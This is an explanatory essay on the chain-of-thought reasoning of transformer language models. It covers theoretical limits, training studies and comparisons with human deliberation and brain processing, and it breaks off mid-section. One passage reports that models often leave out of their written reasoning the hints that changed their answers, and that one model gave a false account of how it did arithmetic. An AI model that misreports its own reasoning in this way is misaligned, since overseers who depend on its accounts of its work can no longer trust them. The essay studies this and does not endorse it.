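A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves a head along an endless tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. Its tape can hold far more than one token can. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token therefore records only what changed, namely the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. Suppose the model has written three tokens so far (we leave out the states):

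| Token | Head was on cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Left |

The model adds up the moves and finds that the head is now on cell 2. It looks for the latest token from a step when the head was on cell 2. That is token 2, so the cell contains a 1. (If there is no such token, the cell still holds its original content.) Finally, a feedforward step looks up what the machine does in its current state when it reads a 1, and the model writes token 4. Each written token simulates one step of the machine.

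Conversely, a computer can run a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more. Comparing every query with every key takes about (n + t)² comparisons, so a transformer with a chain of polynomial length can solve only problems in P.

These proofs use an idealised attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring positions. Softmax gives every position some weight, and the scores in the matching method get very close together. For positions 100 and 101, the inner product is about five billionths less than 1. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a softmax model would need unrealistically large weights to tell such scores apart.

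*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of Turing-completeness for softmax attention. The proof simulates machines that store numbers in counters instead of symbols on a tape, because softmax attention computes averages, which are well suited to counting. But according to Brösamle and Eckstein, this construction needs exponentially many tokens. Their own construction writes about one token per machine step. It stores positions in binary, and the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run it has to handle. Common 16-bit numbers are precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

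### What training finds

If no weights can solve a problem, no model can learn to solve it. But the constructions above show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers from scratch on several tasks, including composing rearrangements of five objects. Some models learned to give only the final answer. Others learned to write each intermediate arrangement and read it back. A third group had the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but never as input, to test whether the benefit comes merely from more detailed teaching. Only the models that wrote the steps solved the task well. Accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, which is chance for a question with five possible answers. Deeper models can learn some of this without writing steps, as the 24-layer models did when they tracked about 310 rearrangements.

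Written steps can make a task learnable even when one pass is enough in theory. The light-switch problem, which computer scientists call parity, is in TC0, but transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to sensitivity, meaning that changing any one input changes the answer. Weights that produce this behaviour occupy a very narrow region that training rarely reaches. If the model writes down whether the light is on after each person, each step depends only on the previous state and one new input. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for parity with written steps than without.

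Amiri and colleagues trained models on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits and left out some of the steps. The models still succeeded when the chain contained about every third step, but not when it was much sparser. Rows of dots helped much less, even when they were longer than the input. The researchers prove that, for transformers whose heads each read a single position, the chain for parity must grow in proportion to the length of the input. They prove the same for multiplying long numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points.

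Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that a model can use only a fixed amount of information about the earlier text when it produces a token. The path problem then needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of connections, and deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros needs a number proportional to the string's length. On these tasks, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly linearly, and its accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers allowed it too few. Since each new token attends to all the earlier ones, a linear number of tokens means at least quadratic computation.

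### One long chain or many short ones

A user with a fixed number of tokens could use them for one long chain of thought or for many short ones followed by a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on the problem of finding which of two targets a starting point is connected to. Under a standard conjecture about TC0, one chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss, because a circuit of constant depth can run all the short chains and count the votes.

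They also trained four-layer models on graphs with a row of junctions. A short path, a long path and a dead end leave each junction, with no labels to tell them apart. Some models trained on chains that always took the shortest path, and others on full searches that included the wrong turns. On graphs with five junctions, the search models found a valid path every time and the shortest-path models never did.

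The shortest-path models couldn't look far enough ahead to choose correctly, so they succeeded only as often as random guessing would. The chance of guessing right is 1/3 at the first junction and 1/4 at each later one, because the unused path from the previous junction adds another wrong option. For five junctions this gives 1 in 768, so it would take more than 500 independent short chains for an even chance of at least one success.

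Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a similar graph. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and voting across chains helped only once each chain was long enough. Many real tasks have more than one short solution, so the advantage of long chains can be much smaller on those tasks.

### When written steps help, and when they hurt

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three models on five common benchmarks. In one condition the models had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, and in the other they could write up to 2,048 tokens. The study used 800 questions per benchmark, except for the coding test, which has 164. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for direct answers and then with written steps.

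| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

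In mathematics, writing out steps helped most on problems that needed many calculations. On school problems with two or three calculations, the 32B model got 53.8% right without written steps and 94.8% with them. On problems with four to six, it got 18.0% right without them and 91.5% with them. The gap was about as large on versions of the problems with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

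Kurtulush had predicted that written steps would hurt on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but they made little difference. The models may already have learned many of the answers in training. The only clear drop was in the smallest model's programming score, and Kurtulush does not explain why. The direct condition on the programming test allowed 256 tokens, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining first.

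These results show what the models had learned to do in a single pass, not that the mathematics problems are too deep for one. A problem with eight calculations could fit into the 28 layers of the smallest model, and the formal bound that inspired the study applies only to prompts of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. Written steps also add computation of every kind, and the study can't separate this from the extra depth. The models were also older and had no special training to reason at length.

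### About 17 bits per token

Each token carries only a small amount of information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the 16-bit numbers in the residual stream. A residual stream of 4,096 such numbers has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites a similar comparison from the AI 2027 scenario and adds that sampling a single token also discards information about the alternatives. Most tokens carry less than the maximum. For example, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 carries only 1 bit.

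The comparison exaggerates the loss, though. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) puts the capacity of a vector at $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$ bits, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of entries the model can use independently and $B$ is the number of values it can distinguish in each. Both can be well below what the hardware allows. The model can also read the lower layers' results from the key-value cache when it processes later tokens.

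Whether 17 bits per token are enough depends on the task. Specifying one of 120 cup arrangements takes 6.9 bits. Specifying the order of a pack of 52 cards takes about 226, so a model needs at least 14 tokens to write it out in full. The Turing machine construction avoids writing everything out by recording only changes. Some experimental models, such as Coconut (Quanta Magazine, 2025), feed the vector itself back into the model instead of a token.

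### Mistakes, and learning to recover from them

Written steps can also pass on mistakes. If the model overlooks the third swap of the cups and writes BCADE again, it can carry out the other five correctly and still end up with the wrong order. Nothing about the written token marks it as wrong. If each step is correct with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time.

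The main reply is that models can learn to check their work and go back. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this with a model trained on direct paths through graphs with three junctions. Its training examples contained no backtracking, but it sometimes backed out of a dead end and found the target. They let it attempt 500,000 problems, kept the chains of steps that a program confirmed as valid, trained the model further on those, and repeated this. After four rounds, its success rate had risen from 21% to 92%. Its chains had also grown longer, much as DeepSeek-R1's did during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

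This is good evidence that training can teach recovery, but the model was very small, and its task had dead ends that made wrong turns obvious and chains that a program could check. With the cups, a forgotten swap leaves an arrangement that looks as plausible as the right one, so the model would have to redo the step to notice the error. Redoing steps could still be worth the extra tokens. If checking caught and corrected nine out of ten errors, the chain of 1,000 steps would come out right about 90% of the time.

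## Does a chain of thought resemble human deliberation?

Most people who work out 17 × 24 in their heads do it in stages, for example 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. A model that writes these three steps before its answer appears to do the same thing. The addition has to come last because it needs both products. But neither product depends on the other, and the brain does a great deal in parallel, so it is less obvious why people don't do both multiplications at once.

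### One decision at a time

A similar limit appears in much simpler tasks. In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two keys with the left hand. Then one of two letters appears, and the person presses one of two keys with the right hand. If the letter comes soon after the tone, the person responds to it late. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, occurs even though the two tasks use different senses and hands.

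The usual explanation, which Alan Welford proposed in 1952 and Harold Pashler later tested in detail, is that people can perceive one thing while they respond to another but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose each task alone takes 400 milliseconds: 100 to perceive, 200 to choose and 100 to press the key. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, counting from the tone, but is still choosing a key for the tone until 300. The choice for the letter then takes until 500 and the key press until 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared. The last column is for a faint letter that takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive.

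| Gap between tone and letter (ms) | Response time to a clear letter (ms) | Response time to a faint letter (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 550 | 550 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 200 | 400 | 450 |
| 400 | 400 | 450 |

When the gap is short, the faint letter adds no extra delay because the person perceives it while waiting, but a harder choice adds the same time at every gap. Experiments have found both patterns, so many psychologists think the bottleneck is in making the choice. Some connect it with a global workspace, a shared mental store of limited capacity. The limit may not be absolute, since some people almost lose the delay on simple tasks after long practice. David Meyer and David Kieras have also argued that people often make their choices one at a time as a strategy.

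A transformer also has a bottleneck, because software picks a single token after each pass. No cause proposed for the human bottleneck resembles this.

### Thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied longer stretches of thought by asking people to talk while they solved problems. One problem in their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver might say that 5 + 5 is 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, so R is odd. The leftmost column adds G to 5, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9. Newell and Simon split the recordings into short statements, charted what the person knew after each one (including the dead ends), and wrote programs that reproduced much of the sequence.

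Anders Ericsson and Simon later set out when such reports can be trusted. They argued that people can report what they are attending to at that moment, such as "R is odd", but not the processes that brought it to mind. A solver can say that 5 + 5 is 10 but not how they remembered it. Asking people to explain themselves is riskier, because it makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored.

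Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested whether thinking aloud changes performance in a 2011 analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did (a correlation of −0.03), while instructions to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance. Think-aloud reports are therefore good evidence of intermediate results and their order, but weaker evidence of anything that passes too quickly for words or never reaches attention.

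A person's spoken words mostly report thinking that would have happened anyway, whereas a model's written steps can be part of the reasoning that produces its answer. In Kurtulush's tests, writing out steps made models far more accurate at mathematics.

### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues timed people on a set of problems and counted the reasoning tokens that their main model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote on the same problems. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering.

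They used seven tasks. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, reused six of them and give these details, with R1's accuracy from their own run:

| Task | Problems | People tested | People correct (%) | R1 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60, for both formats | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | | 95.1 | 94.2 |
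| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Judging logical consistency | 20 | 84 | 83.9 | 100.0 |
| Relations (if A > B and B > C, then A > C) | 84 | 310 | 72.1 | 94.2 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6 | 88.9 |

The seventh was a set of ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, these puzzles required the most thinking from both people and models, and arithmetic required the least.

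*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of tokens R1 generated correlated with people's response times. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response time between problems of the same kind. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven task averages, so a few large differences between tasks could produce it. Five other open models gave similar results.

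Researchers repeated the comparison several times in 2026. Hu and Wang ran OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the six tasks in the table and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and about 0.89 across them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) used new material, 160 pairs of observations such as "Alec works at the renaissance fair" and "They had to make it seem like part of the act". The task was to choose which of two events better explained what happened in between (here, Alec's phone rang during a performance). Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length statistically. The correlations for seven reasoning models then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Hu and Wang made no such adjustment, so reading time may account for part of their higher figures.

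People also tended to make errors on the same items as R1. Arthur's 120 participants were correct 82.5% of the time on the items R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on the items it got wrong.

The match is weaker in other studies. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found problem-by-problem correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five models on the grid puzzles. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items built from invented words and found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more tokens on the items that took people longer, but there was no general match across models. Reasoning training seems to explain only part of the result. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.56 when Hu and colleagues told it to think step by step, compared with 0.64 for R1. Arthur found no significant difference between the two.

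### What the correlation can show

In one of three critical letters that appeared in 2026, Dujmović argued that similar behaviour in people and models doesn't imply a similar mechanism. A bird and a car both take longer over longer journeys, for example, though they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues accept this point. According to Hu and Wang, De Varda's team defends the match between people and models as a fact about how much work a problem demands, not about the procedure that solves it. Of the three claims about humanlike models, the result supports the second, that people and models slow down on the same problems, and leaves the third open.

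Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, raise a more damaging objection. When they varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's chain of thought, or removed it altogether, accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models simply reproduce a pattern in the examples they learned from, in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

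Two later results count against the simplest version of that explanation. Hu and Wang looked at four things that make arithmetic harder, such as having to carry a digit, and the harder version drew more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count ignores the size of the differences, some of which were too small to be reliable. Hu and colleagues tested six models that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1's chains of thought. Their average correlation with people was 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary models they were built from. Imitating long solutions was therefore not enough to make them match people well, and the match probably depends on a model having learned for itself when extra steps lead to a correct answer. R1 is also much larger than most of its imitators, but size can't explain why they did worse than the models they started from.

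### Do the written steps cause the answer?

If a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought, it didn't need the chain to reach that answer. Vankov and colleagues found this on problems that are easy for current models. Other work finds unnecessary steps inside longer chains. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models often keep writing after settling on an answer that researchers can already read from their internal activity. How often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the models early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of the steps on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. It also describes a study in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones,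 and performance on a formal task didn't suffer.

Tomlinson and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2 showed that the steps do matter on harder problems. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a higher effort setting raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. Whether written steps cause an answer therefore depends on whether the model could have reached it without them.

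A chain of thought can influence a model's answer and still misreport how the model reached it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers inserted hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

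The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass. One group of features estimated the sum at around 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

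People also give false explanations of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. In a 2005 experiment on what is now called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photo, then asked people why they had chosen it. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice by details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

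Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by inferring a plausible cause from general knowledge, much as an outside observer would. Claude's account of how it adds fits this well, since its training text includes many descriptions of carrying the 1 but none of Claude's own circuits.

But both are explanations after the fact, which Ericsson and Simon distinguished from reports that people give while they think. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it should be compared with thinking aloud. Even then, a model's failure to mention a hint isn't enough to distinguish it from people, because people thinking aloud also leave out influences they never notice. A larger difference is that people don't need to hear their own words to keep thinking, while a model's later steps draw on the text of its earlier ones, including any mistakes.

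### Words and the language network

A chain of thought consists of words, but much of human reasoning doesn't appear to use the parts of the brain that process language, even though it feels verbal to many people.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned healthy adults and first located each person's language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They then compared hard and easy versions of reasoning tasks. If people reason in language, these areas should be more active during the hard versions.

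| Comparison | Change in the language network's signal (%) |
|---|---|
| Sentences against invented words | +1.55 |
| Finding a rule for lists of numbers against applying a given rule | +0.26 |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 |
| Hard against easy visual patterns | +0.15 |

Only one of the three reasoning effects, the one for finding rules, was statistically reliable, and it was small. The network responded to syllogisms because people have to read them, but it responded no more to hard ones than to easy ones. Harder reasoning increased activity in other areas, which differed between rule-finding and syllogisms.

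Brain scans can't show whether an area is necessary for reasoning, so Kean and colleagues also tested two people with extensive damage to the language areas. Neither could reliably tell who did what in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". One found 19 of 25 rules for number lists and the other 39 of 40, which is in the normal range, and both scored well above average for their age on visual patterns. This is strong evidence that an adult can reason logically with very little language, although the study included only two such patients and didn't test whether language helps children learn to reason.

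De Varda told MIT News that reasoning models probably do their actual computation in an abstract, non-linguistic form, because their chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. That fits how a transformer works, since it computes with vectors. On this view, neither people nor models calculate in words, but a model can carry its top layer's results forward only as tokens. The two patients could keep intermediate results in forms other than words, and one of them drew diagrams of the rules he had found.

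### Starting, stopping and changing course

A person who deliberates also decides whether a problem deserves more thought. In some psychological theories of how people do this, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. In others, people monitor how confident they feel, or weigh the likely benefit of more thought against the time and effort it would take.

Part of the control over how long a model reasons lies outside the model. According to *Exstill*, providers sell thinking as a setting, and OpenAI's runs from none to max. The setting doesn't fix the length of each chain, though. In Hu and Wang's tests, raising the effort level from low to high hardly changed the number of tokens spent on arithmetic, so they describe the setting as an upper limit. Within that limit, the model ends the chain itself by producing a token that closes the reasoning.

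Wang tested whether people and models stop for similar reasons by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. Some failed attempts were short and made few changes to the grid, which suggests that people had given up. Models, however, produced longer chains when they failed. The ratio of successful to failed length was about twice as high for people as for models. So a model can spend more effort on the same puzzles that people spend more effort on, but still differ from people in when it persists.

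The evidence has some weak points. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. The intuitive task gave a similar result, but in one of two analyses of the relational problems, longer attempts were more successful for both people and models. Each model made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, too few to settle whether longer attempts succeed more often.

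Models also seem less flexible about changing course. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports that, across more than 170,000 chains, models fell back on simple default strategies as tasks got harder. Words such as "wait" look like a change of mind but can be little more than habit. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers suppressed "wait", "hmm" and similar words in a small model trained on R1's chains. Its answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter and hardly less accurate. That model is one of the imitators whose effort matched people's poorly, so larger reasoning models may make better use of such words. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that training can also make a model better at backing out of dead ends.

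### A person with paper

A chain of thought is perhaps more like a person's notes than like inner speech. Someone who multiplies 4,817 by 2,964 on paper writes down each partial product because they couldn't hold them all in mind. Most people would fail without the paper, just as models fail at many problems when they have to answer without a chain of thought. Thinking aloud doesn't improve accuracy in this way. Notes also remain available, and a model can likewise look up the first line of its chain exactly after 10,000 tokens. Unrehearsed words fade from a person's verbal short-term memory within a few seconds.

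The brain evidence also fits the comparison between a chain of thought and working on paper. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, digits and diagrams help people by letting them offload intermediate results, but are not the medium in which they think. Even an unfaithful chain resembles the working of a pupil who guesses the answer and then fills in the steps because the teacher expects them.

A person can stop writing and think. Given 17 × 24, they might spend ten seconds working through several steps in their head and write only 408. A model has only a single forward pass between one token and the next, so the written steps in its chain of thought have to serve both as notes and as the thinking a person does between notes.

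## Can a stack of layers do what feedback loops do in the brain?

When a person thinks without writing, activity in the brain can loop back to the same neurons for another round of processing. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, but it has dozens of layers, and each layer can take the place of one round.

### The first sweep and the feedback after it

When an image appears, a wave of activity travels from the visual areas at the back of the brain towards the front. Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema called it the fast feedforward sweep. According to *Measuring unconscious cognition*, they compared 48 studies of how soon different brain areas respond and found that the wave reaches most of the cortex within about 150 milliseconds. Each stage therefore has only about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time between two spikes of an active neuron. A neuron that passes the signal on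 with its next spike has almost no time to take feedback into account, so the leading edge of the wave works much like a transformer's forward pass.

The feed-forward sweep is enough for some quick judgements. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, reports that people can tell in less than 150 milliseconds whether a new scene contains an animal. They can still do this when another image, called a mask, appears about 30 milliseconds after the scene. The mask hardly affects their fastest responses, which suggests that the mask's signals never catch up with those from the scene. VanRullen thinks awareness of the scene may take much longer and probably needs feedback.

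There is no sharp boundary between the feedforward sweep and the feedback. Neurons within one area can already influence each other during the first 100 milliseconds, according to *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that feedback can reach the next lower area in as little as 10 milliseconds.

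Harder images seem to need feedback loops. In 2019, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues collected hundreds of images that people and monkeys recognised better than feedforward networks did. They recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway. They could read the object's identity from this activity about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images that the networks recognised about as well as people and monkeys did. Ordinary feedforward networks also predicted the later part of the neurons' response poorly. Shallow networks with recurrent connections and very deep networks without them both predicted it better, so in this case extra layers had a similar effect to extra rounds of recurrent processing.

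Kar and DiCarlo later tested whether the brain depends on the feedback loops. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes how they silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in macaques during an object recognition task. The macaques did much worse on images whose content becomes readable from neural activity late, but hardly any worse on those whose content becomes readable early.

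Tim Kietzmann and colleagues, also in 2019, followed activity in the human visual system over the first 300 milliseconds after an image appeared. The patterns changed considerably within each area, and information seemed to flow in both directions between areas. Recurrent networks reproduced these changes clearly better than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it leaves open whether a much deeper feedforward network would have done as well.

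### Unrolling a loop

Extra layers can replace extra steps of a loop, because any loop that runs for a fixed number of steps has an equivalent stack of layers. Suppose a network has to colour in a line of six squares from the left. At each step, it colours any blank square next to a coloured one.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | ■□□□□□ | ■■□□□□ | ■■■□□□ | ■■■■□□ |
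| Recurrent network | | Block A | Block A again | Block A again |
| Stack of three layers | | Layer 1 (copy of A) | Layer 2 (copy of A) | Layer 3 (copy of A) |

The recurrent network uses one block of weights three times. The stack has three layers, and if each of them contains a copy of that block, it gives exactly the same result. Computer scientists call this unrolling the loop. If $x$ is the input and $h_k$ is the state after step $k$, the two networks compute

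$$\text{loop: } h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x), x), x), \qquad \text{stack: } h_3 = f_3(f_2(f_1(h_0, x), x), x)$$

The loop is the special case in which $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the same function. For a fixed number of steps, a stack can therefore do everything a loop of the same size can do, and more.

However, the recurrent network has to learn the colouring rule only once, while an ordinary transformer has to learn it separately in every layer that uses it. The same problem arises when a fact is stored in the weights of layer 20 but the model doesn't need it until layer 30, after layer 20 has run.

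A stack also can't run for longer when a problem needs more steps. Colouring all six squares takes five steps, so the recurrent network runs for two more steps, but the stack has no layers left. A transformer could take a shortcut on this task, because attention can pass information from the first square directly to all the others. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for following the five cups through any number of swaps.

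Finally, a recurrent network can stay active without any input. When people imagine a picture, activity flows from high-level visual areas down to low-level ones, the reverse of the order in early perception, according to *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference and its reversal during imagery*. This happens without input from the retina. A transformer, by contrast, computes nothing until software gives it a token.

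### Layers and milliseconds

Unrolling shows that a stack of layers could do what a feedback loop does over time. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) investigated whether layers do this in language models by comparing one with brain recordings. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. For each layer, they used the model's vectors to predict the brain signal at many moments, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after it, and noted when the prediction was best.

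| Area | Correlation between layer number and time of best prediction |
|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 0.93 |

In the temporal pole, GPT-2 XL's first layer matched brain activity best about 100 milliseconds before a word began, and its last layer about 400 milliseconds after. A match before the word begins can come from the listener's expectations or from the preceding words. Artificial layers made by blending the model's first and last layers gave weaker correlations, so a gradual shift from the previous word to the present one doesn't fully explain the order. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern.

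The sequence unfolded within single areas as well as from one area to the next. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that each area may use a recurrent process over time in place of the model's stack of layers. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers are very similar and the 48 points are far from independent. A layer also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the best-matching layer comes relatively earlier as models grow.

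Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared models' layers with human decisions. They tested 18 language models and two vision models in six domains, with human data for five of them. One task was to name the capital of a US state such as Illinois, where the right answer is Springfield but Chicago comes to mind more easily. They used the logit lens to see which answer a model favoured partway through. This method treats a middle layer's vector as if it came from the last layer and converts it into next-token probabilities.

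Suppose the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago in four successive layers are −0.5, −2, −1 and 1.5. Chicago's lead is largest in layer 2, at 2 units, and the model ends up with Springfield, so its "change of mind" score is 2. Its time to decision is four layers, because Springfield is ahead only from the fourth layer on. Both scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind score was not higher for syllogisms or for questions about gender stereotypes. On the capitals, the tempting answer was ahead at first in a medium-sized model with 13 billion parameters, and then the right answer overtook it. The tempting answer stayed ahead in the smallest model, and the right one was ahead throughout in the largest.

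The researchers also had records of how people hesitated, such as how often they pressed backspace while typing a capital, or how far they moved the mouse towards "fish" before classifying a whale as a mammal. In many cases, adding the layer-by-layer scores to the model's final probabilities gave better predictions of people's accuracy, response times and hesitations than the final probabilities alone. For many other combinations of score, model and human measure, the score was almost unrelated to the measure. Larger models matched people better on syllogisms but worse on classifying animals. This is some evidence that similar questions are difficult for a model during a forward pass and for a person making a decision, but it doesn't show that the two follow the same procedure.

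### A workspace in the brain

Neuroscientists also connect loops with making one piece of information available to many parts of the brain. In 1988, Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for vision or movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. In his theory, a global workspace connects them. Once information enters the workspace, all the other processes can use it, so a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The person has no access to the rest of the brain's processing.

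Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of global workspace theory in which neurons with long-range connections form the workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache write that when information enters the workspace, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, they expect activity that passes a threshold to grow suddenly, spread widely and keep itself going through feedback. They call this transition ignition. They expect weaker activity to stay local and die away.

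A transformer can't keep activity going in this way within a forward pass. In July 2026, however, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of a workspace's functions had appeared in Claude without anyone designing them. They take no position on whether these functions involve any subjective experience.

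### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, because the model doesn't encode information in the same way there as in its last layer. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this by measuring what a middle layer's vector does to later output. They calculated how a tiny change in each entry of the vector would change each entry of the last layer's vectors, at the same position and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged these tables over 1,000 texts:

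$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

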